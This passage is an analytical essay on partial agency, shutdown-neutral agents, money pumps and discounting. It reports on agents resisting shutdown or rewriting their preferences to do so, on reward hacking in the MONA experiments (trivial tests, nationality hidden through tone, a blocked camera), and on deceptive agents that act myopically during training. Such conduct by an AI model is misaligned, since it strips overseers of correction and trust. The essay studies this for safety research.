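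This isn't a money pump, because the agent prefers what it gets to what it had, both in advance and once it knows when shutdown will come. Even if it ends up with 11 coins after an early shutdown and reflects that it would probably have had 1,000, it has no preference between those outcomes.

The agent's loss is a drain if someone else gets the coins. For example, a rival that takes over the agent's remaining work would pay one coin and expect to gain about 970. If the unearned coins never come into existence, the agent has forgone them, but nobody has drained it.

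A second trade makes the loss easier to see. Suppose the designers scaled the agent's utilities to match the original odds of shutdown, 1% early and 99% late. After accepting the first offer, the agent still weighs outcomes by these odds. A bettor now offers to pay it one coin if shutdown comes late, provided it pays 10 coins if shutdown comes early. By the agent's weights, this bet is worth $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 10 = 0.89$ coins. At the real odds, now 99% early and 1% late, the agent loses an average of 9.89 coins to the bettor. The agent with the correcting term would accept the bet at any odds. This agent wouldn't, but it can't adjust the odds it accepts after somebody changes the chance of shutdown.

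Ignoring the channel also protects the agent from threats that use it. If a blackmailer threatens to raise the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, a full agent that maximises expected coins would pay up to about 970 coins to prevent it, while the neutral, partial agent would pay nothing. How many coins each agent would lose depends on whether it meets more blackmailers or more people offering bribes.

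Thornley discusses a case with the same structure and treats it as a real drawback. His agent raises money for its user and can earn \$1 by working or \$2 by stealing. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, and a late shutdown would bring a further \$100. The neutral agent steals, although this cuts the user's expected gain from \$100 to \$3. Thornley replies that every design short of perfect alignment will sometimes choose badly, and that this agent at least lets people switch it off and retrain it, for instance by lowering the value it places on stolen money. The pressure to change the agent comes from the user, who minds the loss, rather than from the agent itself.

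### The pump that remains

Under Neutrality+, a working agent can rank nearly all the options it will face, because they all give some chance to the same trajectory lengths. Preferential gaps, and the dispute over Completeness, therefore matter little for this design. A more serious problem is that neutral agents violate Independence, as Thornley acknowledges in a footnote, and his example can be turned into a money pump.

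Take two options that both allow shutdown after one step or two:

- **X:** an 80% chance of one step and 1 coin, and a 20% chance of two steps and 6 coins.
- **Y:** a 20% chance of one step and 1 coin, and an 80% chance of two steps and 5 coins.

Y resembles resisting shutdown because it makes the longer run likelier but costs a coin in that run. The neutral agent prefers X. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the agent gets to play. On heads it receives X or Y, depending on how it has set a switch, and on tails it gets two steps and 1 coin for certain. Before the toss, the two-step runs average about 1.8 coins with the switch at X and about 2.8 with it at Y, because under Y more of them come from heads, where they bring more coins than on tails. One-step runs bring 1 coin either way. So, with utilities on an equal scale, the agent will pay a cent to move the switch from X to Y. If the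 toss lands heads, it prefers X again and pays another cent to move the switch back.

It has then lost two cents on heads or one on tails, and could have had the same prospects without paying. This is a money pump by the agent's own standard, with the same structure as Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox. An agent with foresight would refuse to pay, but before the toss it would still wish it could bind itself to choose Y. Soares and colleagues call this *managing the news*, which means arranging in advance to resist shutdown after good news or to seek it after bad news. An agent that rewrote its preferences to prefer Y would later resist shutdown.

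Thornley accepts this concern but argues that rewriting its own preferences would probably be hard for an agent and take a lot of resources, and that people can make it harder still. A neutral agent won't use extra resources to hide the attempt, so overseers would probably notice and shut it down. If the agent could rewrite itself freely, its best plan would be close to shutting down immediately unless it received the very best news. Thornley considers that plan benign.

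His answer on cost depends on the numbers. In his example, an agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown for it, and charging the agent \$1 deters it. But if the agent weights the two lengths equally, the robot is still worth building at any price below about 42 cents. All three of his answers also concern whether people could catch or tolerate the change, and the agent still has a reason to make it. So although the coin offer puts no reflective pressure on a POST-agent, gambles like this one do if the agent can foresee them.

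Causal indifference avoids this particular pump. An agent that calculates as if something outside its control had set the instruction doesn't treat the instruction as evidence about the coin, so it values each branch the same way before and after the toss. But Thornley's complaint about Armstrong's design also applies to causal indifference, which specifies what the agent should maximise but not how to train an agent to maximise it.

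## The case that training decides which channels an agent uses

Engineers build most modern AI systems by choosing a training process rather than writing in a utility function. Training repeatedly adjusts the system towards whatever scored well, and the system's way of choosing comes out of that process. So perhaps training, rather than reflection or a carefully designed preference, decides which channels an agent uses. On this third view, an agent learns to use a channel if training rewarded it for doing so and otherwise goes on ignoring it, however much it loses as a result, so exploitation changes the agent only where those losses feed back into its learning.

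In *Partial Agency*, Demski offers this view as a "tentative resolution" to a puzzle. He had long assumed that full agents would win out, yet training and natural selection produce many partial ones. He proposes that selection processes produce partial agents by default. To learn, a system has to do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback each time, so learning tends to divide experience into episodes. Even reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and credits early actions for later rewards, usually discounts those rewards. Events far enough ahead count for so little that they might as well belong to a different episode.

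He knows of no learning algorithm that reliably rewards full agency, but he doesn't claim that they all produce partial agents. He also advises against building a partial agent by adding balanced incentives to a full optimiser to cancel its interest in one channel. Armstrong's compensation for shutdown works this way.

### The manipulator and the free rider

A learner that could influence its own future data might lower its total error by making later questions easier. Demski argues that training won't favour this, because other predictors would also benefit from the easier questions without sacrificing accuracy to bring them about.

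Suppose a system forecasts by mixing the forecasts of many simple predictors, giving more weight to those with better records. It scores each predictor by log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. Log-loss is measured in nats, and each nat of loss divides a predictor's weight by $e \approx 2.72$.

Rounds come in pairs. Predictor M, the manipulator, gives a distorted forecast in the first round, which costs it 1 nat more than an honest one would. As long as M has enough weight in the mixture, the distortion changes the world so that the next round is easy for everyone. Predictor F, the free rider, forecasts honestly in both rounds. With some illustrative numbers, the losses in nats are:

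| | First round | Second round | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any honest predictor, if nobody manipulates | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| M | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| F, in the same world as M | 1 | 0 | 1 |

M's manipulation lowers everyone's losses, including its own. But F's loss is still 1 nat lower than M's in every cycle, so M's odds against F fall by a factor of $e$ each time. If they start with equal weight, M has less than 1% of their combined weight after five cycles. Eventually M has too little weight to change the world, and the loss in the second round returns to 3 nats, which leaves F worse off too. M's weight still doesn't recover, because the update depends only on how well each predictor forecast, not on which of them made the round easy to predict.

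Demski gives a version of this argument for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and initially gives more weight to simpler ones. He is replying to Shah, who had traced partial agency to algorithms that treat their data points as independent. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume independence, yet hypotheses that manipulate the data still lose out to free riders, which benefit from the manipulation without doing any themselves. Something similar should happen inside a neural network. The parts that manipulate one example to make the next easier are penalised for it, while every part that can give the easy answer shares the credit.

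The argument has gaps, some of which Demski points out. The parts of a network that manipulate the data may happen to be the same parts that benefit from the manipulation. Or training may produce a component that plans towards a goal of its own, and other parts may have too little information about its plan to get some of the gains. The argument also leaves out self-fulfilling forecasts, where the benefit is immediate.

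This result depends on M and F forecasting in the same world. If they forecast in separate worlds, F would lose 4 nats per cycle and M would lose 2, so M's odds would *rise* by a factor of $e^2$ (about 7.4) each cycle.

### Evolutionary search

One commenter on Demski's essay thought the argument would not apply to evolutionary search, which keeps a population of models, copies those that score well, discards those that score badly and makes random changes.

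In the commenter's example, models must predict random labels in the first round, so none can beat chance. A large value of one parameter makes the second round easier but does not affect how a model answers it. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the current score, so it would not systematically raise this one. The commenter expected evolutionary search to raise it, because models with a large value would do better in the second round. Demski asked why those models would do better than others, since the round becomes easier for the whole population. The commenter then agreed that the example was wrong and withdrew the general claim about evolutionary search.

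Demski also doubted that the method could apply to a system that learns while acting in a world nobody can reset. To decide which version of the system to keep, the search would have to match each piece of feedback to a version. The simplest way is to assign the feedback to whichever version was running at the time, which is itself a myopic assumption.

The retraction was right for models that share one stream of data, but it doesn't cover a population in which each model has its own environment. The following year, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested such populations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They built two small tests of whether learners would pick up incentives to change their own future data. A learner passes if it doesn't act on the incentive.

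One test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The learner's rule counted only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect. The other test required two forecasts. The best guess for one quantity was 0, but guessing above 0.5 made the other quantity easier to predict in the next round.

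Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the rewards and the learners' own learning rule stayed the same, the learners now often failed, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

The free-rider argument explains why. Each learner stayed in its own copy of the environment, so a cooperator kept the benefits of cooperating. A learner that started to defect among cooperators earned an extra half point for one step. It then lost half a point on every later step while its neighbours broke even, so the copying tended to remove it.

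The paper identifies two ways the incentive reached the learners. Comparing learners over several steps credits them for effects that a one-step rule leaves out. When the experimenters replaced population-based training with another outer method that summed rewards over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

The other way works even if the learner considers only immediate rewards. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the last step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards. To isolate this effect, the experimenters used a single learner that averaged the immediate rewards following each action and usually chose the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs it learned mostly to cooperate, and it continued to do so even in runs of 50,000 steps. Whenever defecting began to look better, the learner defected several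 times in a row, and the bad rewards from the second defection onwards lowered the average for defecting again. This result required a contrived start, in which the learner had one artificial memory of defecting and getting a bad reward, and its first step followed cooperation. Without this start, the learner always ended up defecting.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. A cooperator's extra point then goes to whichever learner comes next, which discourages cooperation by creating free riders. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The averaging learner did not end up mostly cooperating in any of its 30 runs.

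The remedy failed in a more lifelike test, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each recommendation increased the user's interest in that topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained normally. Swapping environments made no significant difference to this effect. The experimenters suggest that swapping was unsuitable there because the copies of the environment become different over time, so a good recommendation in one may be a bad one in another.

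These learners were tiny (the whole policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number), so the results are little guide to how often large systems would do the same. But they show that adding a second layer of selection can lead learners to use a channel they had ignored, even when the measure of success stays the same. Selection between competing firms might have this effect on the systems they use. Applying the result to current training methods, one commenter on the essay *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that reward-seeking agents should learn to defect in prisoner's dilemmas if training adjusts individual actions, but could learn to collude if it selects between whole policies.

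### Losses that teach the learner nothing

The environment may respond to an agent's general way of acting as well as to its individual actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose that in a trial, a single car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers don't know which to expect. The trial may well favour careful driving. But once many careful cars are on the road and people know they are careful, drivers may cut them off more often. The paper cites reports of drivers bullying timid autonomous cars.

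The simplest case is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. An agent can take one opaque box, or take that box and a transparent one with a smaller sum inside. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one behind. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the predictor fills the opaque box with 10 points with probability $p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent's policy takes only that box. The transparent box always holds 5. The expected rewards are

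$$\text{one box: } 10p, \qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p + 5.$$

For any value of $p$, taking both boxes earns 5 more points than taking one. But the policy earns $5 + 5p$ on average, so the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. A learner that compares the two actions under its current policy moves towards taking both and ends up with 5.

The paper proves a general version of this for learners that estimate the value of each action, become accurate in these estimates in the long run, and increasingly pick the action they rate highest. Such a learner can only settle on a *ratifiable* policy, where every action the policy takes is a best one given that the agent follows that policy. This is the same kind of fixed point as the price-taking seller's, with other agents' predictions in place of the price. A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to the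 policy, but the learner may never reach it. Suppose you must choose between two cities, and Death will look for you in the one he predicts you'll choose. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city with probability one half, and a learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't settle on that.

This theorem weakens the argument that exploited agents repair themselves. If the predictor's prize rises from 10 points to 1,000, the learner gives up 995 points in every round but still settles on taking both boxes. The loss reduces the reward for both actions equally, so the learner can't detect it by comparing them. The same would be true if an exploiter charged the agent a fee for its known habits, regardless of how the agent acted on that occasion. A loss changes what the agent learns only if it reduces the reward for some of the options that the learning process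 compares more than for others.

The learner can still settle on taking one box if it stops trying the other action, because its estimate for that action may then stay wrong. If whole policies compete, each facing its own predictor, the policy that takes one box scores 10 and beats the one that scores 5. The theorem also concerns learners that build no model of how their environment works. As Shah suggested, a system that reasoned about the predictor could discover the loss without trying the alternative. Researchers still use Newcomb's problem to test new kinds of learner, as in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

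### Training language models one step at a time

If training decides which channels an agent uses, designers could keep a channel out of use by never rewarding it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models at Google DeepMind. They were worried about *reward hacking*, where a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, and particularly about hacks that need several steps. For instance, a system might use an early step to make a later evaluation easier to pass.

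Their method trains each action $a$ in situation $s$ on

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use the actual later rewards in place of the estimate. So the system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. The causal diagrams from *Agent Incentives* confirm what this removes. No chain of arrows runs from the action through later situations to anything the system is trained on, so it has no incentive to control them. It does still have an incentive to influence the approval.

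The experimenters compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same rewards.

Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not asked to consider how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, the paper's co-author David Lindner gave the example of a problem about counting items in a list, where the model tests only the empty list and then submits code that always returns zero. Trained with MONA instead, Gemini scored lower on its own tests but higher on better tests that the experimenters had held back.

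**Judging loan applications.** The same model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model learned to convey it through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the experimenters changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The MONA-trained model was about as accurate as possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities didn't affect its decisions.

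In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a block going in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead used one block to hide the hole from the camera, then pushed both blocks in. The MONA agent pushed in only one block, as intended.

MONA optimises only one step at a time, so it will usually earn less of the reward that ordinary training maximises. In these environments the lost reward came from cheating, so losing it did no harm, but elsewhere it could. The paper's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which leading players took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. How well MONA does depends heavily on the overseer's foresight. If approval matches the true long-run value of each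 action under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If approval matches what an expert would go on to achieve after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

The paper advises against using the method on the systems of its time, whose hacks people could usually still catch. Shah, its senior author, had said in his exchange with Demski that he expected any kind of partial agency that training could produce either to handicap powerful systems too much or not to work at all.

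A further experiment shows how easily training can bring back an excluded channel. The experimenters had a fixed copy of a model complete the loan decision and used the result as the approval, instead of asking an overseer for an estimate. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the approval now rewarded the effect on the decision. Oesterheld (2019) makes a related point about any agent that maximises an overseer's score. If the overseer scores an action by its expected value, the agent's behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. So an agent trained step by step can still learn to use a channel that its overseer takes into account.

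Rewarding a channel doesn't guarantee that a system will learn to use it, either. In an experiment that the paper calls inconclusive, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each was guaranteed to value the item more than the other did in exactly half of the auctions, so they could have taken turns winning at a very low price. With ordinary training they tried taking turns, sometimes by hinting at their limits in messages or in the size of their bids, and earned more when it worked. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The experimenters blame the difficulty of training two models at once over long episodes.

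Leaving a channel unrewarded also doesn't remove a habit that is already there. Filan asked why MONA didn't produce trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the rating model probably favoured thorough tests a little, although nobody had told it to, and that the language model wasn't inclined to write trivial ones to begin with. The MONA experimenters never tried rewarding correctness alone. In the loan experiment, the researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that its earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality. So the training that decides which channels a language model uses includes everything it learned before the final stage.

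### Full agents that behave myopically during training

Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher whose notion of myopia prompted Demski's essay, raised an objection that applies to all of these results. A full agent can behave myopically during training, in which case training would not select against it. Such an agent might discount the future heavily, or it might be deceptive, doing what training rewards for now because it has other plans for later.

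He also thinks full agents may be simpler to learn, because using every available channel is a simple rule, while using some and ignoring others is mathematically odd. A learning process that prefers simple models could therefore favour full agents, and he expects Solomonoff induction in particular to do so.

Demski replied that simplicity affects only where learning starts. If manipulation worsens a predictor's score in every cycle, that predictor must lose eventually, although manipulators might be common in practice because learning stops before then. Solomonoff induction halves a hypothesis's starting weight for every extra bit it takes to describe. If M in the earlier example is 20 bits shorter than F, it starts with odds of about a million to one in its favour. If F gains 1 nat on M per cycle, it overtakes M after 14 cycles, and M's weight falls below 1% after 19.

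That calculation assumes that M keeps giving up reward to manipulate. A full agent that gives the same forecasts as F throughout training gives up no reward, so its odds stay at a million to one however long training continues. Demski accepted Hubinger's point about discounting and deception. His claim was only about what training rewards, and training that rewards myopic behaviour equally rewards a myopic agent and one that is biding its time.

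*Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same distinction between myopic training and myopic *cognition*, and says that the first may not produce the second. In the MONA experiments, models stopped hacking in the environments where they were trained, but the experiments don't show whether a more capable model would stay myopic elsewhere. One commenter on the essay cites the results of Krueger and colleagues as a reason to doubt that rewarding the right behaviour will ever be enough, and expects that training will also have to put pressure on how a model works internally.

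## Trades against agents that ignore future rewards

Training can leave an agent with little or no interest in what happens after the current step, and many people care less about next year than about today. Demski remarks in passing in *Partial Agency* that a patient agent can money-pump a steep discounter, but he gives no example. If he is right, both these agents and these people should be easy to exploit. In the simplest case, the patient agent gets rich at the discounter's expense, but not through a money pump.

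### Selling next year's income

Suppose an agent receives 100 every year and halves the value of a reward for each year it has to wait. Next year's 100 is then worth 50 to it today. A buyer who takes off only 5% a year values it at 95. The agent sells next year's 100 to the buyer for 60 today, and they repeat the trade every year.

In the first year the agent has 160 to spend, its own 100 plus the buyer's 60. After that it has only 60 a year, because each year's income already belongs to the buyer. After ten years it has spent 700 instead of 1,000. The buyer is 300 ahead and also owns the following year's 100.

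Yet the agent gains 10 from each sale by its own standard. In the first year, it values its present and future income at $100 + 50 + 25 + \dots = 200$ without the sales and $160 + 30 + 15 + \dots = 220$ with them. It would be just as happy to sell all its future income at once for 120, even though the buyer would have paid up to 1,900 and the agent would have nothing from the second year on.

No cleverer series of trades can turn this into a money pump. If $r_i$ is the reward in year $i$, the agent always ranks its options by the same total,

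$$r_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}r_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}r_2 + \dots$$

In later years the agent leaves out the terms already past and doubles the rest for each year gone by, but neither step changes which option ranks highest. Each trade it accepts therefore raises this total, so a series of such trades can't lower it. The agent is the victim of a drain. As with the middleman, competition between buyers would shrink the loss, here from 40 a year to about 5.

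The agent may still regret the sale in the second year, when it has already spent the 60 and would have another 100 to spend if it hadn't sold. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* describes a steep discounter who spends a fortune on a wild weekend and regrets it on Monday, because people value a pleasure differently once it is over. But an agent that regrets the sale is ignoring the year in which it enjoyed the money. The regret also gives it no reason to refuse the next sale, because next year's 100 is still worth only 50 to it.

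All this assumes that the agent really cares half as much about next year as about this one. Early economists mostly thought of impatience as a fault. As Callender recounts, Arthur Pigou blamed a "faulty telescopic faculty" and Frank Ramsey a "weakness of imagination". An agent with Pigou's fault cares about next year as much as this one but underestimates what the money will be worth to it then. Each sale therefore costs it 40 by its own standard, and it would stop selling if it saw the future more clearly. Economists since Paul Samuelson have mostly accepted high discount rates as a matter of taste, and criticise people only if their preferences reverse as time passes.

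### A task scheduled today and cancelled tomorrow

Such a reversal does make a money pump possible. Take an agent that gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day, however distant. Somebody offers it a task that costs 6 tomorrow and returns 10 the day after. Today the task is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 2,$$

so the agent pays 1 to schedule it. When tomorrow comes, the agent counts the cost in full, and the task is worth

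$$-6 + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = -1.$$

It pays 0.5 to cancel. It has now spent 1.5 and is back where it started.

The agent is worse off by the standards of both days. By the first day's standards, the two payments together are worth −1.25, while refusing both offers would have been worth 0. On the second day, the agent has paid 0.5 to get rid of something it paid 1 to get. So this is a money pump, as long as the agent didn't foresee the cancellation. It may have known that both offers were coming and been wrong only about what it would want on the second day.

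The trader doesn't need to be patient, because it never pays anything out and gains from both fees at any discount rate. But Callender points out that only someone who knows that the agent will change its mind, and at what prices, can exploit it. A trader who asked 1.5 for the cancellation would fail, because the agent would rather do the task. The agent would then come out 1 ahead by the first day's standard. A trader who knew the exact limits could charge almost 2 for scheduling and almost 1 for cancelling.

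How much a trader can take from an agent depends on how much the agent's valuations change overnight, which has little to do with how steeply it discounts. Suppose the trader offers a claim to 100, payable the day after tomorrow. Today the half-weight agent cares equally about tomorrow and the day after, so it agrees to pay 99 tomorrow for the claim. Tomorrow the claim is worth only 50 to the agent, so it sells the claim back for 51, losing 48.

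Callender gives an example of a discounter that is almost steady, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 on today and the next two days. (For a steady one, the last weight would be 0.25.) This agent is more impatient than the half-weight agent, but it can lose at most 2 through the same kind of trade. Today it would sell a claim for a little over 48, payable tomorrow, and tomorrow it would buy the claim back for a little under 50.

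Demski's remark is therefore wrong about steep discounting as such. A patient trader can drain an agent whose weights on future rewards shrink at a steady rate, but can't pump it. If the weights shrink unevenly, any trader who knows the right prices can pump the agent, patient or not, until the agent learns to expect its own changes of mind.

### Weights that depend on who is deciding

Demski later suggested describing agents like these with what he calls *generalised objectives*. An ordinary objective gives each reward a single weight, whereas a generalised objective gives each decision its own set of weights, with $f_n(i)$ being the weight that decision $n$ gives to reward $i$.

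The agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if these weights can't be written without reference to $n$. Multiplying all the weights of one decision by the same positive number doesn't change what the agent chooses, so weights that differ between decisions only by such a factor don't make the agent inconsistent. The table gives the weights for the two agents above and for a fully myopic one.

| Agent and decision | Today's reward | Tomorrow's | The day after's |
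|---|---|---|---|
| Halves at each step, deciding today | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Halves at each step, deciding tomorrow | past | 1 | 1/2 |
| Half weight on all later days, deciding today | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half weight on all later days, deciding tomorrow | past | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fully myopic, deciding today | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully myopic, deciding tomorrow | past | 1 | 0 |

Tomorrow the halving agent will give each remaining reward twice the weight it gives it today, so its decisions on the two days agree. No single multiplier turns the half-weight agent's weights today into its weights tomorrow, because today it counts the second and third rewards equally, and tomorrow it will count the second twice as much as the third. The scheduling trade exploits this disagreement.

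Halving is one case of exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for each step of delay. If the weights depend only on the delay, this is the only consistent pattern with positive weights. Write $d(k)$ for the weight on a reward $k$ steps away, with $d(0) = 1$. Seen from now, the rewards at steps $k$ and $k+1$ have weights in the ratio $d(k+1)/d(k)$. Seen from step $k$ itself, the ratio is $d(1)/d(0)$. Consistency requires the two ratios to be equal, so

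$$d(k+1) = d(1)\,d(k), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad d(k) = d(1)^k.$$

Callender traces the standing of exponential discounting in economics to a 1955 result of this kind by Robert Strotz. The condition about delay is necessary, however. An agent that gave half weight to everything after one particular Monday, and kept those weights when Tuesday arrived, would be consistent without discounting exponentially, because its weights depend on the date rather than the delay.

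An uneven pattern of discounting doesn't prove that anyone can exploit the person who has it. Many people prefer \$100 now to \$120 in a week, but also prefer \$120 in a year and a week to \$100 in a year. They express both preferences on the same day, and a year later they may still want to wait for the \$120. To find out whether they change their minds, a researcher has to ask the same people twice. Callender cites an experiment in rural Nigeria that did so, in which 43.4% of the subjects reversed their ranking of the same two rewards. Only about half of those had also shown the uneven pattern. Some of the others had unexpectedly lost income, which is a good reason to change a plan and one that a trader couldn't easily have predicted.

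### What each agent would pay to bind itself

Suppose that scheduling and cancelling the task are both free, and that the half-weight agent realises it will cancel. Unless it prevents this, it will get nothing from the task. If it could make itself do the task, the task would be worth 2 to it today, so it would pay up to 2 to bind tomorrow's choice and is therefore under reflective pressure to change.

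If the agent could make all its future choices follow today's weights, it would be perfectly patient from tomorrow on, because today it gives every later day the same weight. This works only if the agent has a last day. Over an endless future the weights have no finite sum, and Demski notes that the limit of no discounting isn't always well defined. He expects many systems to modify themselves towards greater consistency, and gives this as a reason to doubt his own conjecture that no learning set-up can reliably produce full agency.

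But an agent can be consistent without being patient. The halving agent would pay nothing to bind its later choices, because they already follow today's weights. After its first sale, it would even pay up to 10 to stay impatient. It expects to have 60 a year from next year on, which is worth 60 to it today. If it became patient next year and stopped selling, it would have nothing that year and 100 in every year after, which is worth only 50 to it today.

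**An agent that gives later rewards no weight at all** would pay nothing either. By Demski's test it is inconsistent, because it gives tomorrow's reward a weight of 0 today and 1 tomorrow. But today the agent has no preferences about what happens tomorrow, so tomorrow's choice can't conflict with them. The agent is the extreme case of exponential discounting, with a discount factor of zero.

An agent that ignores future rewards can still lose almost all its income. If it receives 100 a day, it will sell tomorrow's 100 for a cent today. Anyone who makes this trade with it every day will leave it with 100.01 on the first day and a cent a day after that. On the second day it would be better off if it hadn't sold on the first, but it will make the same sale again. It acts like a series of different people, each able to sell the next one's wages. Unlike the half-weight agent, it never makes a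 sale that is a mistake by its own standard on the day of the sale.

AI researchers still have a reason to want such an agent. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as giving up reward now to get more later, which an agent with no interest in later rewards shouldn't do. But the essay also warns that this kind of myopia can fail to prevent deception.

Even steady weights don't guarantee consistency if somebody predicts the agent's choices. In the version of Newcomb's problem described earlier, a policy of taking one box earns 10 and a policy of taking both earns 5. Suppose the halving agent will face this problem next year and the predictor hasn't made its prediction yet. The difference of 5 is worth 2.5 today, so the agent would pay up to 2.5 to bind itself to taking one box. Next year, when the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, taking both will look better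 by 5. Demski uses a case like this to show that generalised objectives don't capture every kind of inconsistency. The inconsistency here comes from ignoring the predictor's expectations, not from how the agent weighs future rewards.

### How a drain ends

Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that society would eventually divide into patient households that own everything and impatient ones that own nothing. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proved a version of this in which the most patient household ends up with all the capital. Hayashi (2020) describes the other households as economically "perishing", regardless of their earnings or initial capital.

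Agents that ignore future rewards can lose their wealth without anyone tricking them. A household with discount factor $\beta$ (the weight it gives to next year) gains by saving a little more as long as $\beta(1+r) > 1$, where $r$ is the return on capital. As capital accumulates, $r$ falls, so a household with $\beta = 0.95$ keeps saving until the return reaches about 5.3%. A household with $\beta = 0.5$ would need a return of 100% to hold on to its capital, so it spends its capital instead. Even a household with $\beta = 0.94$ would need 6.4%, so it also loses all its capital, but more slowly.

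Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that in a continuous-time version of the model, the most patient household owns all the capital after some *finite* time. Households in this version can't borrow, so an impatient household can use up its capital but can't sell next year's wages the way the halving agent did.

With complete markets, where people can trade claims on every future contingency, that floor disappears. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that discount factors and beliefs alone determine which traders survive in these markets. A trader who doesn't survive eventually consumes almost nothing, whatever income it started with.

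Their equations also make it possible to work out the speed. Suppose an impatient and a patient trader have the same beliefs and logarithmic utility (each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them). Their consumption in year $t$ then satisfies

$$\frac{c_{\text{impatient}}(t)}{c_{\text{patient}}(t)} = \left(\frac{\beta_{\text{impatient}}}{\beta_{\text{patient}}}\right)^{t} \times \frac{c_{\text{impatient}}(0)}{c_{\text{patient}}(0)}.$$

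If the patient trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and they start out consuming equal amounts, the impatient one falls to a hundredth of the other's consumption after roughly this long:

| Impatient trader's discount factor | Years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 85 |
| 0.94 | 435 |
| 0.949 | 4,400 |

So the halving agent would lose nearly everything within a decade, while a trader only slightly less patient than its rivals could last for centuries. These times also depend on how much the traders dislike uneven consumption. They all double if the traders' relative risk aversion is 2 rather than 1, the value for logarithmic utility.

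Mistaken beliefs shrink a trader's share in the same way. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader a *survival index*,

$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_s \rho(s) \ln \frac{\rho(s)}{\rho_i(s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the true probability of outcome $s$ and $\rho_i(s)$ is the probability that the trader gives it. The sum measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth, in the same nats that scored the manipulator and the free rider. A trader whose index is below somebody else's eventually vanishes.

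Patience can therefore make up for a false model. Suppose two traders bet once a year on a fair coin. The first knows it is fair and has a discount factor of 0.94. The second thinks it lands heads 55% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.95. The second trader's false belief is a disadvantage of about 0.005 nats a year, and the first trader's impatience is a disadvantage of about 0.011, so the second trader wins in the end. The price of a bet on heads then settles at 55% of its payout, although the coin is fair. If the second trader had thought the chance of heads was 60%, its false belief would have been a disadvantage of 0.02 nats a year and it would have lost.

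This weakens the idea that markets will eliminate blind agents. Markets do so reliably only if the agents are otherwise alike, and Blume and Easley found that even then they may not do so if the markets are incomplete, meaning that some trades are impossible. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) finds that survival also depends on attitudes to risk, in a model where traders disagree about how fast the economy grows.

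Impatient households don't always lose everything. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy where new households keep arriving with no wealth. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient households still end up owning all the capital or some less patient ones keep a share.

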